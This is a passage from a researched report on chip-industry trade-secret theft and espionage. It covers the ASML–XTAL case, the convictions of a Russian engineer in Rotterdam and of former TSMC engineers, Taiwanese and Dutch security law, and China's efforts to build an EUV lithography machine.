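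ASML (2019) rejected the label of "Chinese espionage" the same day. Wennink, then chief executive, blamed a handful of employees in Silicon Valley. VOA reported that ASML had confirmed they took "large files" on memory sticks. Six days later the board added that the former employees had Chinese and US nationalities and had wanted to enrich themselves. It said ASML had found no evidence of "any direct Chinese government involvement".

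ASML's lawyers had argued nearly the opposite in court a few months before. Patrick Ryan, their lead, called the theft "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government". He alleged that Yu had set up both companies at the direction of Jingyuan Han, the head of China Oriental, who also held Communist Party posts. A colleague said ASML had evidence that the Chinese government was funding Dongfang. The judge told ASML to keep to its allegations against XTAL, so the jury never decided what part China had played.

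The lawyers' version was meant to persuade an American jury. The board wanted its version to protect sales in China, ASML's third-largest market, and it had to answer shareholders who asked Wennink why ASML had not disclosed the case earlier, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Wins $845 Million Trade-Theft Case Against Bankrupt XTAL*. The word "direct" in the board's statement also leaves much unresolved.

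The Samsung contract is evidence for ASML's version, since anyone stealing for the Chinese state had no obvious need for a South Korean customer. However, Dongfang signed a research agreement in 2015 with a microelectronics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2019, after the verdict, the authorities gave it a broad patent covering correction software, and the industry ministry later named it a "little giant", a title that often brings new investment. These facts are evidence that the state supported the company, not that it ordered the theft.

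Anna Puglisi of CSET argued that such cases look anecdotal one by one but together show the government's involvement. A pattern makes state involvement more likely in general, but it can't show who gave instructions in this case. China's foreign ministry called the allegations "malicious hype". On the public evidence, the most likely explanation is a private theft that fitted Chinese industrial policy and did the founder no harm in China.

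### Dongfang after the judgment

In February 2022 ASML disclosed in its *Annual Report 2021* that it had learned of reports of Dongfang marketing products in China that could infringe ASML's rights. Bloomberg's *ASML Warns Chinese Rival May Be Infringing Its Trade Secrets* reported that ASML had asked certain customers not to help Dongfang. According to van Gerven's *ASML warns about IP-infringing Chinese ‘rival’*, ASML also told the Chinese authorities and said it was ready to take legal action "if appropriate". ASML did not say that it had examined the products and found its code in them.

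Dongfang called the reports about it "false information" (Reuters' *Chinese company denies alleged IP infringement of ASML* (2022)). It also said in the state-run Global Times that it had developed its technology independently and respected intellectual property. If ASML's experts were right that Dongfang's engineers had access to Brion's code on the shared server, the denial does not explain why.

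Dongfang now also sells inspection equipment for chip factories. In July it was seeking 2.5 billion yuan (roughly $350 million) from a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, and the exchange had begun questioning it about its application. Its prospectus still lists chipmaking software as a main business, according to Zhitongcaijing's *Dongfang Jingyuan Science and Technology Innovation Board's IPO* (2026).

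### The employee in China

ASML disclosed another theft in February 2023. It wrote in its annual report for 2022 that a former employee in China had misappropriated data about proprietary technology. Elsewhere in the report, it admitted that unauthorised access to data had made the theft possible.

ASML did not describe the data. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that it came from Teamcenter, a Siemens program in which ASML's teams share technical information about their machines, including details of lithography systems. According to their account, carried by the Taipei Times (2023), the theft took place within the previous couple of months and involved no hardware. They did not say which machines the files described or how many files the employee took. Those details matter a great deal because a shared database can hold anything from a routine parts list to the design of an important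 module.

Based on its initial findings, ASML did not believe the theft was material to its business. "Material" here means important to investors, and for a company of ASML's size a loss must be large to qualify. ASML's sales in 2022 were about €21 billion, so a loss of €200 million would have been less than 1 per cent of them. A stolen file could therefore save a Chinese manufacturer a year of work even if its loss mattered little to ASML's shareholders.

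BBC's *US-China chip war* reported that ASML also said the incident might have violated export controls, and that it had informed the Dutch and US authorities. Sending a controlled file abroad, or letting someone there open it, can count as an export. A company whose files are stolen can therefore have to answer to regulators for failing to prevent the theft.

The employee's motive is less clear than in the XTAL case. Two people familiar with ASML's inquiry told Bloomberg that the employee had potential ties to a Chinese state-sponsored entity and had stolen the data for it (Dissent, 2023, *Ex-ASML Employee Accused of Data Theft Is Being Probed for Ties*). The Dutch newspaper NRC later reported that the employee had gone to work for Huawei, the Chinese electronics maker. Neither report establishes who has the files now. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said he was not aware of ASML's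 accusation.

### Break-ins through the network

ASML's designs are also at risk from hackers outside the company. In March 2015 ASML admitted that intruders had entered its systems but said they had reached no "valuable" files. Silicon UK's *Chipmaker ASML Admits IP Theft, But Rejects China Claim* reports that some media blamed Chinese state hackers, which ASML did not confirm. In its report for 2022, ASML described a growing number of attacks on itself and on its suppliers and customers. It does not control those companies' systems, so it could not protect its designs by securing only its own network. ASML holds training sessions on information security for its ten main suppliers and for neighbouring companies.

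The best-documented intrusion at another Dutch chip company was at NXP, which makes chips for cars and payment cards. NRC reported in November 2023 that a hacking group called Chimera, which researchers link to China, had been inside NXP's network from late 2017 until early 2020. The hackers logged in with employees' accounts, looked for chip designs and sent what they took to ordinary cloud storage services. NXP learned of the break-in only after investigators of an attack on the Dutch airline Transavia found traces that led to NXP. The company said it had suffered no material damage.

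| Case | What the owner lost | How it found out |
|---|---|---|
| XTAL, 2015 | Full source code of one software product, and manuals | Checked a departed engineer's computer |
| ASML employee in China, disclosed 2023 | Technical files from a shared database | Not public |
| Intrusion at ASML, 2015 | Nothing "valuable", according to ASML | Not public |
| Intrusion at NXP, 2017–2020 | Reportedly chip designs; extent not public | Traces found after an attack on an airline |

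Insiders knew where the useful files were and, in the XTAL case, took a complete product. The hackers who broke into NXP had to search, but they had more than two years to do it. XTAL was easier to catch because it tried to sell a competing program to one of ASML's customers. A thief who uses the files only inside a Chinese research project gives the owner no such clue. The most successful thefts are therefore the least likely to be among the known cases.

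### What a civil court can do

A trade-secret owner can ask a court for money and for an injunction, an order that forbids the other side to do something. ASML obtained both. It claimed the development costs that XTAL had saved through the theft. This kind of claim helps owners who discover a theft early, because they can recover a large sum before the thief has earned anything or taken a sale from them.

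The owner must also show that it made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret. XTAL argued that ASML had not, but the jury disagreed. A defendant in the 2023 case could try the same argument with more evidence, since ASML itself has written that its controls failed to stop an employee from reaching the data. However, the law does not require protection to be perfect.

The value of a damages award depends on what the defendant owns. The judgment against XTAL was more than 30 times the value of its Samsung contract. An award of that size may deter an established company with assets to lose, but a start-up can go bankrupt and its founders can begin again elsewhere.

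The injunction was more useful. It barred XTAL from further developing the products that ASML said contained its secrets and, for a time, from doing any work in Brion's field. It also explicitly allowed ASML to tell XTAL's customers about the verdict. But the injunction was against XTAL, and the judgment included no ruling against Dongfang.

To stop Dongfang selling in China, ASML would probably have to sue there. It would need to prove again that the product contained its secrets, this time without the broad right to inspect an opponent's files that American procedure gives. A 2019 change to Chinese law helps by shifting part of the burden of proof to the defendant once the owner has made a preliminary case, but ASML still warns investors that its rights are difficult to enforce in some countries. As far as is publicly known, it has not sued Dongfang.

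American courts have more influence over Chinese companies that sell abroad. Motorola Solutions won a verdict of about $765 million in Chicago in 2020 against the Chinese radio maker Hytera. In 2024 the judge briefly banned Hytera from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world because it had continued a related lawsuit in China against the court's orders. Hytera had foreign customers to lose, so it had much more to fear from such a ban than a company that sells lithography software mainly to Chinese fabs.

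ASML's request to its customers may have been its most practical remedy, since a fab that needs ASML's scanners has reason not to offend the company. This pressure weakens as export controls tighten, because a Chinese fab that can no longer buy ASML's best machines has less to lose by buying Dongfang's software.

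## Insiders on trial: a Russian engineer in the Netherlands and the TSMC secrets case in Taiwan

A criminal court can imprison a thief who has no money to pay damages. In 2025 and 2026, courts in Rotterdam and Taiwan imprisoned engineers for passing on chipmaking files. In the Dutch case, the files went to Russia, which is under Western sanctions. In the Taiwanese case, they went to a subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with machines.

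### The engineer in Rotterdam

The defendant in the Dutch case was a Russian engineer whom the press called German A., because Dutch courts do not publish defendants' names. He worked in the Dutch chip industry from 2015 to 2024, for ASML and NXP among others. The law firm Duane Morris also lists Mapper Lithography, a Delft company that developed electron-beam machines, among his employers. He had been in custody since August 2024.

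Prosecutors accused the engineer of breaking the EU's sanctions against Russia and stealing company secrets. At a hearing in February 2025, summarized by the Dutch IT publication Computable, they described folders of chipmaking information on a hard disk, files shared through Google Drive, and several short trips to Russia, where they said he had probably delivered USB sticks in person. The court also discussed a message from the Dutch intelligence service AIVD, which reported contact between the engineer and an employee of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service (DutchNews.nl, 2025).

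On 10 July 2025 the court sentenced him to three years in prison. It found that for more than four years he had downloaded files he did not need for his work (NV, *Prison time for Dutch man who leaked semiconductor designs to Russia*, 2025). Between January 2023 and August 2024 he shared files with a person in Russia through Google Drive and Telegram, according to Duane Morris' summary of the judgment, *Netherlands* (2025). The court did not accept his explanation that he had only wanted to keep up his professional knowledge (Ali, *German engineer sentenced to three years for leaking ASML and NXP technology*, 2025). His offences included computer trespass and breach of sanctions, and AFP's *Dutch court jails 'chip spy' Russian for three years* (2025) also lists embezzlement of trade secrets.

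The court acquitted him of carrying files to Russia on USB sticks and, the Associated Press (2025) reported, of taking payment. NL Times' *Court sentences Russian man to 3 years in prison* explains that the sentence was lower because prosecutors had not proved a sale. The Moscow Times' *Dutch Court Sentences Russian to 3 Years for Sharing Microchip Technology* (2025) describes the recipient as Russian intelligence, but other accounts of the judgment mention only a person in Russia. The AIVD's message makes a link to the SVR plausible but does not show that the SVR received these files.

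As far as is publicly known, nobody has appealed. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*, a guide for lawyers, lists the district court's ruling among the main Dutch sanctions cases.

### What the Dutch files were worth

The files contained information for setting up chip production lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025). In an article reposted on the forum SemiWiki, the newspaper NRC reported that the engineer thought they would help establish a new chip factory in Russia. But specialists told NRC that the information was fairly generic and widespread, even though the companies had marked it confidential.

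Such documents could still save a new factory some mistakes. Missiles and drones mostly use chips far older than the processors that train AI, and Russia struggles to make even those, so ordinary process knowledge has some military value there. But that knowledge would not let Russia build a scanner. Nothing public suggests that the files described an EUV machine in enough detail to copy any major part of it, and Russia would still have had to get production equipment past the sanctions.

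The court called sharing technology with Russia "extremely serious" because it could help the country's military. For a sanctions offence, it hardly matters that someone could, with effort, have found much of the same information elsewhere.

### The photographs from TSMC

In the Taiwanese case, Chen Li-ming, a yield engineer at TSMC's Fab 12 in Hsinchu, left to join the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. From August 2023 he asked former colleagues for confidential information about TSMC's 2 nm process, then its most advanced.

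Two engineers still at TSMC, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, opened files on their work laptops, and Chen Li-ming photographed the screens with a phone. They did this in a meeting room outside TSMC's secure area, in restaurants and at home, according to *台積電內鬼洩密案 陳力銘等3人上訴、其餘被告不上訴確定*, a report by 王 in Taiwan's Liberty Times. A third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, sent pictures of files on an even newer process. Domino Theory, citing the court's summary of facts, reports that he got into the database with an unsuspecting colleague's password.

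The court wrote that these last files concerned a 14-*angstrom* process. An angstrom is a tenth of a nanometre, so the files came from the generation after 2 nm. Some English reports mistakenly describe a "14-nanometre" process, which would make the files ten years out of date. The confusion probably comes from the legal category, which covers all processes of 14 nanometres and finer.

Chen Li-ming wanted to sell etching machines to TSMC. Before TSMC buys one for a particular step, it tests the machine on wafers from the real process. Tokyo Electron already supplied etching machines for other TSMC processes and wanted to qualify for 2 nm. With TSMC's experimental results, Tokyo Electron could see what its machine had to achieve and adjust it. According to 王, the machine did not pass the test in late 2024, and Chen Li-ming went on collecting files until May 2025 in the hope of reversing the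 decision or qualifying for another step. He wanted the 14-angstrom files to estimate how much of that future business Tokyo Electron could win.

TSMC's monitoring system detected staff opening an unusual number of process files in a short time. The company investigated and reported the case to prosecutors on 8 July 2025, almost two years after the first photographs. Liu Yi-chun, the prosecutor in charge, later told the magazine Business Today that her main worry was the motive (譚, in *台積電「二奈米竊密案」判決 3關鍵確立法律新紅線*). Japan, South Korea and the United States all have companies that make chips to order, and she suspected that the files were meant for one of TSMC's competitors.

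Nothing made public shows that any file reached Rapidus, a new company that aims to make 2 nm chips, and the prosecutors' final account was about etcher sales. The suspicion was still reasonable, because Japan is funding Rapidus and the company's chairman used to run Tokyo Electron. Fortune (2025) reported that Tokyo Electron had to deal with both the Japanese and Taiwanese governments over the affair.

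### Tokyo Electron's part

Tokyo Electron dismissed Chen Li-ming and cooperated with the investigation. It said it had found no evidence that the 2 nm technology had leaked to third parties. The statement did not cover how much its own staff had seen. Investigators later found TSMC secrets still in the subsidiary's cloud storage.

Lu Yi-yin, a senior marketing employee at the subsidiary, had deleted some of the pictures in June 2025. The files reappeared for unexplained reasons, and Lu then told the company, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電洩密案定讞！前工程師陳力銘判關10年 陳韋傑不認罪判關6年*. Liu said Tokyo Electron's lawyers told prosecutors about the deletion themselves and handed over the recovered files.

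In December 2025 prosecutors charged the subsidiary too, for failing to supervise Chen Li-ming, and asked for a fine of NT$120 million. Taiwan News reports that it was the first company charged under the National Security Act over core technology. A month later prosecutors indicted Chen Wei-chieh and Lu, and brought further charges against Chen Li-ming and the company (Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026)).

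The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its verdicts on 27 April 2026. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) lists most of the sentences and the prison terms prosecutors had sought for the first three engineers.

| Defendant | Sought | Sentence | State of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | 14 years | 10 years | Final, July 2026 |
| Chen Wei-chieh | Not reported | 6 years | Final, July 2026 |
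| Wu Ping-chun | 9 years | 3 years | Final; withdrew appeal |
| Ko Yi-ping | 7 years | 2 years | Final; did not appeal |
| Lu Yi-yin | Not reported | 10 months, suspended, and NT$1 million | Pending in July 2026 |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | NT$120 million | NT$150 million, suspended | Final, May 2026 |

The defendants' punishments differed largely because some cooperated more than others. Wu, Ko and Chen Li-ming pleaded guilty, and the court imposed no penalty on Chen Li-ming for the 14-angstrom files because he had named Chen Wei-chieh as their source. Chen Wei-chieh admitted copying and sending the files but denied breaking the National Security Act. In its March 2026 detention ruling, the court noted that he had replaced his phone and work laptop soon after learning of the investigation.

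The Supreme Court rejected the appeals of both Chens on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Lu's appeal was still pending then, and no decision on it is publicly known.

Tokyo Electron Taiwan avoids the fine if it pays NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury within a year. 聯合新聞網 reports that the court took into account that the company had admitted guilt and that it and its parent had settled with TSMC. The two payments total about $4.6 million, or roughly 0.03 per cent of the parent's annual sales. The risk of losing TSMC as a customer is a much stronger deterrent than the money, which alone will not deter a company of that size.

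After the verdict, Tokyo Electron said that neither the investigation nor the judgment had found organised involvement by the company. *台積洩密案判決出爐 東京威力科創遭罰1.5億元* (魏) reports that the company had also agreed with its customer on principles for protecting and sharing secrets.

### Why each side holds the other's secrets

The agreement covers sharing as well as protection because TSMC cannot stop giving information to Tokyo Electron. How well an etcher works depends on the wafer. In a 2 nm transistor, thin sheets of silicon are stacked, and the fab has to remove the material between them without damaging the sheets. The toolmaker therefore needs to know which materials are there, how thick they are and what went wrong on the last test wafers. TSMC gives its suppliers information about part of its process in confidence, and the engineers in this case took information that it had decided to withhold.

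Chipmakers also hold toolmakers' secrets. A chipmaker has the toolmaker's machines, manuals and settings in its fab for many years, and its engineers learn the machines' weaknesses, which would be useful to a rival toolmaker. Service engineers, meanwhile, work inside the fabs of competing chipmakers. ASML's correction software, the program stolen in the XTAL case, relies on measurements from customers' test wafers, so ASML also has to keep each customer's data separate.

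Supplier concentration can both reduce and increase this exposure. Suppose three advanced chipmakers each buy ten kinds of machine. If each kind has one supplier, secrets change hands in 3 × 10 = 30 relationships. If each chipmaker used two suppliers for every kind, there would be 60. With fewer suppliers, there are fewer places from which a secret can leak, but each supplier then knows something about all three chipmakers, and a single break-in could expose them all.

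Tokyo Electron competes in etching with the American companies Lam Research and Applied Materials, and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. A toolmaker that fails to qualify at TSMC for a manufacturing step loses much of the market for that step, possibly for a whole generation of chips, which gives its sales staff a strong motive to cheat. ASML has no such motive in EUV, because TSMC has no other supplier and wants ASML's machines to work.

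TSMC could not easily have punished Tokyo Electron by dropping it as a supplier, though, because the Japanese company makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with resist for EUV scanners and develop them afterwards. That dependence may have helped the two companies settle, but neither has said so.

Taiwanese prosecutors have also looked at other recipients in friendly countries. In April 2026 they were investigating Lo Wei-jen, a former TSMC executive whom the company accuses of passing secrets to Intel, Domino Theory reports. Intel has rejected the allegation. A rival in an allied country often has more immediate use for TSMC's latest process than a Chinese company does, because it can already buy the machines that the process needs. Most discussion of chip espionage is still about China, and the Chinese company Huawei does recruit engineers from foreign suppliers.

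### Sanctions law and core-technology law

The Dutch and Taiwanese laws treat the same act quite differently.

| | Netherlands | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | EU sanctions against Russia | National Security Act |
| What makes the transfer a serious crime | The country it goes to | The technology, and the intent to use it abroad |
| Would a transfer to Japan count? | No | Yes |
| Company charged | None | Tokyo Electron Taiwan |

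EU sanctions forbid giving Russia "technical assistance" with listed goods, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that a file was valuable or even secret. Dutch prosecutors could also have used export-control law, but a lawyer quoted by WorldECR (2025) thought they chose sanctions "probably for technical reasons of Dutch criminal law". If the engineer had sent the same files to Japan, the sanctions charge would not have applied, leaving only the offences against his employers.

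A wider Dutch espionage law took effect in May 2025, too late for this case. It sets a prison sentence of up to eight years for secretly passing sensitive information to a foreign government, or acting for one in other ways that harm Dutch interests. Prosecutors have to show a link to a foreign state, so the law would not obviously cover a sale to a foreign company.

Taiwan's parliament amended the National Security Act in May 2022 to protect "national core key technologies", meaning those whose loss to foreigners would seriously damage national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development (Chambers' *Investing In... 2026*). Obtaining such secrets for any foreign country carries 5 to 12 years in prison, according to TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022). Taking them with the intent to use them abroad, the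 offence in the TSMC case, carries up to ten years. The rules only took effect in December 2023, when the government published a list of 22 technologies (Taipei Times, 2023). It added ten more in 2024 (Chuang and Hsiao, in *Taiwan tightens tech export controls, adds 10 key technologies to protection list*).

Critics had raised opposite objections. An editorial in the Taipei Times (2021) warned that core technologies would be hard to define and that the state might interfere too much in business. Liu, who later prosecuted the TSMC case, complained that the law was too weak. She said convictions were much harder because a prosecutor must prove that the information was both a trade secret and a listed technology (Taipei Times, 2023).

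The convictions partly answer Liu's complaint, though TSMC made the evidence unusually easy to gather by sending staff from its research, production, IT, finance and legal departments to help. The editorial's worry now looks stronger, because the listed category for chipmaking also includes the key gases, chemicals and equipment. Almost any supplier to TSMC's advanced fabs therefore handles core technology.

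The hardest point to prove was the intent to use the secrets abroad, since everyone involved worked in Taiwan. Prosecutors usually look for emails or contracts that show such a plan, but in the TSMC case they relied on common industry knowledge. They argued that Tokyo Electron does its main research in Japan, so data taken to improve its etchers would have to go there, and that engineers with the defendants' experience must have known this. The court largely accepted the argument. Taken far enough, it could turn nearly every theft by a foreign toolmaker's local staff into a national security crime, even if the only aim was a sale. The law can be defended on the ground that TSMC loses its lead whatever the thief's motive.

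### Checking people and keeping processes at home

Both governments also try to prevent such thefts. The Dutch civilian and military intelligence services warned in their annual reports of April 2025 that China and Russia were trying to obtain Dutch technology through espionage and through ordinary business and research contacts. That month, the Dutch government opened a consultation on a draft law that would require screening of researchers and master's students who want access to sensitive technology at universities and research institutes.

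That law would not have stopped the engineer in Rotterdam, who worked for companies. ASML and NXP do their own checks, within the limits of Dutch privacy and employment law.

Taiwan also restricts travel. The 2022 amendments require people in key industries to get permission to go to China, according to the Taipei Times (2022). The rule mainly targets people whose work on core technology receives government funding.

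Taiwan also limits which processes TSMC may take abroad. In April 2025 parliament gave the government more power to block foreign investments by Taiwanese companies, and officials said that TSMC's newest process must stay in Taiwan. As a rule of thumb, they first said that foreign fabs should be at least one generation behind, and in late 2025 they spoke of two. This helps protect Taiwan's secrets by keeping the engineers who develop each process in one country and under one set of laws. But it also keeps the newest production where a war or blockade would cut it off, which makes everyone else's supply somewhat less secure.

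The most common objection to screening people is that it discriminates by nationality. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled against a measure that barred Iranians from certain nuclear-related courses and sites, because the government had not justified treating a whole nationality as a risk. Nationality is also a poor predictor of who will leak. A nationality check might have drawn attention to the Russian engineer, but it would have passed the engineers in the TSMC case, who were local staff.

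Supporters answer that some governments pressure citizens abroad or their families, and that ignoring this would be naive. The 2025 draft named no countries and proposed looking at each person's background and connections. That is fairer than a ban, but officials who count family ties or a state scholarship as a risk will still refuse people from some countries far more often than others.

Screening also has a problem with numbers. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access in a year and ten of them would leak something. A check that catches half of the ten, and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the others, gives

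5 correct warnings and 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200 false ones.

The check would cast suspicion on about 40 innocent people for every real risk. The figures are invented, but leaks are rare enough that any realistic check will have this weakness. False warnings are tolerable if they lead to a closer look, but much less so if they end an application.

Universities add that delays and suspicion will send good researchers to other countries, and that science depends on open exchange. The government replies that the law would cover only a short list of technologies and leave most research alone. Companies also have an interest in open borders. ASML said in 2024 that about 40 per cent of its staff in the Netherlands were not Dutch.

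Closer control of files would avoid much of this dispute. For over four years, the Russian engineer downloaded documents he did not need, and TSMC eventually caught its own staff when its system detected the same kind of behaviour. A company can watch for that without asking where anyone was born. But this means monitoring every employee, and a system strict enough to stop a leak early will also slow down engineers who have good reasons to read widely.

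## The Shenzhen prototype: can China copy an EUV machine, and how soon?

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, the southern city where Huawei is based. The machine produced EUV light but had made no working chips. Monitoring downloads can protect files, but it can't stop an engineer from retiring and taking a job in China. How soon China can turn the prototype into a scanner for volume production depends on how much of ASML's know-how people can carry with them, and how much can be learned only by building and running machines for years.

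### What Reuters reported

The team finished the prototype in early 2025 and was testing it when Reuters reported on it that December. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced scanner is about the size of a school bus. The engineers had tried to match ASML's dimensions, failed, and made the prototype many times larger to get more power.

The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. The official goal is to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

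The evidence for these claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Former ASML engineers built the machine; it makes EUV light but no working chips | Two unnamed people |
| Official target of 2028 | The same two people |
| Poor optics are the main reason it lags behind ASML's machines | The same two people |
| Huawei coordinates the work | Those two and a third person |
| Recruits worked under false names | One person described a case; another confirmed the practice |
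| Parts from Nikon and Canon | One of the two and an additional source |
| Signing bonuses | Government policy documents |
| Huawei recruiters approached ASML staff | Two current ASML employees |

The documents and the ASML employees show that China was recruiting, which few people doubted. The claim that the machine exists and produces light rests on two people whose motives are unknown. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters, and nobody has shown the machine in public. The account is still believable, partly because the sources stressed that the machine had poor optics and had not made any chips, which they probably would not have done if they wanted to impress or alarm readers.

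Little about the machine has emerged since. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reported that the machine had not yet exposed a wafer.

### Recruits, graduates and used parts

China began an aggressive search for chip experts working abroad in 2019. According to policy documents Reuters reviewed, signing bonuses started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and recruits could get help buying a home. Recently retired ASML engineers born in China were prime targets because they knew sensitive details and had fewer professional ties to hold them back.

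One veteran was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the compound he recognised former ASML colleagues, who were also using false names, and his new employers told him to use those names. Nobody outside the compound was to know what they were building or that they were there.

The team also needed parts that Chinese companies could not yet make. It salvaged some from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the final buyer. This is separate from the claim that a complete ASML machine reached China. Canon told Reuters it was not aware of reports that its components were in the prototype, and Nikon declined to comment. AI Futures Project points out that used parts let Chinese engineers continue their research while domestic suppliers catch up. The supply is too small and irregular to support a production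 line.

About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and workers who reassemble a part successfully get a bonus. The filming makes sense as a way to record tacit knowledge for the next worker, such as which piece has to go in first.

The veterans mattered more than the graduates or the parts. Reuters' sources said that copying the machines without them would have been nearly impossible. The light source, for example, has to hit 50,000 tin droplets a second. If the light flickers, the cause could be the droplet generator, the timing of the laser or the flow of gas in the vessel. A drawing shows how these parts fit together, but not which one usually fails. Someone who spent years working on the source can guess, and also remembers the designs that ASML tried and dropped.

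China's chip industry has benefited from outside expertise before. AI Futures Project says that Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and the engineers he brought with him turned the Chinese chipmaker SMIC into a global company.

ASML told Reuters that it can't control where former employees work, but that their confidentiality agreements still bind them and only selected staff have access to its EUV knowledge. Reuters could not establish whether ASML had sued anyone involved in the Chinese project. A court win outside China does little to stop work in Beijing, as ASML found after its 2019 judgment against XTAL.

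### Where experience stops helping

Engineers from ASML know how its machines work, but Zeiss makes the mirrors. Most of the people who know how to make those mirrors are based in Oberkochen, and nothing in the Reuters investigation suggests that the Shenzhen project recruited any of them.

A rule of thumb from optics, the Maréchal criterion, gives an idea of how accurate the mirrors must be. An optical system forms a nearly perfect image if the light waves passing through it are off by no more than about a fourteenth of a wavelength on average. For EUV that is

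13.5 / 14 ≈ 0.96 nanometres

for the whole system. A bump on a mirror counts double, because the light's path changes on the way in and again on the way out. If the errors of the six projection mirrors are independent, they add up with the square root of six, so each mirror may be off by at most

0.96 / (2 × √6) ≈ 0.2 nanometres.

This tolerance is about the width of an atom across the full surface of a large curved mirror. For light of 193 nanometres, the same rule allows a total error of nearly 14 nanometres, so experience with DUV lenses doesn't carry over directly. The workshop can't polish more accurately than it can measure, so it also has to develop equally accurate measuring instruments.

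Even Zeiss takes a long time to make the optics for EUV machines. According to *Без Zeiss не было бы современных чипов* (2026), some mirrors take several months to make, and a projection system for the newest machines weighs about 12 tonnes and has more than 40,000 parts. ASML has lent Zeiss €1.91 billion and paid it another €1.19 billion in advance to expand production. Money alone won't quickly remove the optics bottleneck in China if Zeiss can't quickly remove its own with both money and decades of practice.

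One of Reuters' sources said that the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, a state institute in north-eastern China, had managed to feed EUV light into the prototype's optical system, making the machine operational. This is real progress, but an optical system can transmit light long before it can form a sharp image.

Reliability is another thing that recruits can't bring with them. Suppose a scanner has 100 modules and stops whenever one of them fails. If each module works 99.9 per cent of the time, the scanner works

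0.999^100 ≈ 0.90, or 90 per cent of the time.

With modules that work 99 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 37 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate why a machine whose parts are each slightly worse can be useless to a fab. Engineers find the weak parts by running machines for years and fixing what breaks, and ASML did much of this inside its customers' fabs.

### The light source shown in October

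China seems to have moved fastest on the light source. Several teams are working on it, at least two of them publicly.

Lin Nan, who worked on light sources at ASML, leads a team whose EUV source uses a solid-state laser instead of the carbon dioxide laser that Trumpf makes for ASML. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the team turned 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, against the 5.5 per cent needed for commercial use, and believes the design could reach nearly 6 per cent. At 3.42 per cent, the laser has to be about 60 per cent more powerful than at 5.5 per cent to produce the same amount of light. Reuters names Lin among the experts China recruited from abroad, but Asia Times says it is unclear whether Lin is in charge of the Shenzhen laboratory. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which creates its plasma partly with an electric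 discharge, has reached around 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts for ASML's production sources.

In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a complete light-source system at an industry fair in Shanghai. Former members of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded the company in 2024. Its system fires a laser at tin droplets, as ASML's does, and staff said 90 per cent of it was Chinese-made. HK01's *挑戰ASML壟斷？* lists a 1,000-watt laser, a conversion efficiency above 2 per cent, more than 15 watts of EUV light, and over 100 hours of continuous operation.

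The company did not switch the system on at the fair, so all these figures are its own. They are at least consistent, since 2 per cent of 1,000 watts is 20 watts. But Tom's Hardware suspects, in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, that Langdao measures its light at the plasma, while ASML measures after the collector, and this is almost certainly right. A collector catches only part of the light and reflects at most about 70 per cent of what it catches, so well under 15 of those 20 watts would get past it.

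Suppose, generously, that all 15 watts did. ASML needed 250 watts for 125 wafers an hour, so an otherwise equal scanner would manage about

125 × 15 / 250 = 7.5 wafers an hour.

A government might want such a machine even though no commercial fab would. If it ran half the time, it would make about 33,000 exposures a year. With 20 EUV layers per chip, that is enough for about 1,600 wafers, or roughly 100,000 large processors, including faulty ones. This assumes mirrors as good as Zeiss's, which nobody in China has shown they can make. Still, a slow machine could be useful for military chips or a small AI cluster long before it could compete with ASML's machines.

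Langdao's staff, more cautious than the headlines, expected to need three to five years before they could produce even this low-power source in volume. They told 聯合新聞網 that the missing 10 per cent is mainly key parts that are blocked from import. Chinese firms can make these parts too, but theirs are less stable. Langdao's more powerful source has only passed a test of its basic principle. SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close links to Huawei, showed at most a small model of an EUV machine at a trade fair this autumn.

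South Korean specialists saw political motives in the display. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, who thinks China wants to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects have to show results and attract new money. Both motives are plausible, but the light source is real either way. Ahn makes a stronger point when he says he has yet to hear of a factory using, in mass production, a Chinese 193-nanometre scanner that drew attention a few years ago.

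### A forecast from ASML's history

In June 2026, the AI Futures Project published the most explicit forecast so far of when China will catch up. It defines success as large-scale commercial chip production, either at 5 nm with Chinese EUV scanners or at 7 nm with Chinese immersion scanners, so a laboratory machine that prints a few working chips doesn't count.

The forecast uses ASML's history in two ways. One measures how long the whole industry took from starting on a technology to using it commercially, and adds that time to the year China started. For EUV, that took the 23 years from the 1997 consortium to TSMC's 5 nm chips. China's effort began either in 2015, when the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" set EUV as a goal, or around 2021, when Huawei and several new toolmakers took up the work:

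- 2015 + 23 = 2038
- 2021 + 23 = 2044

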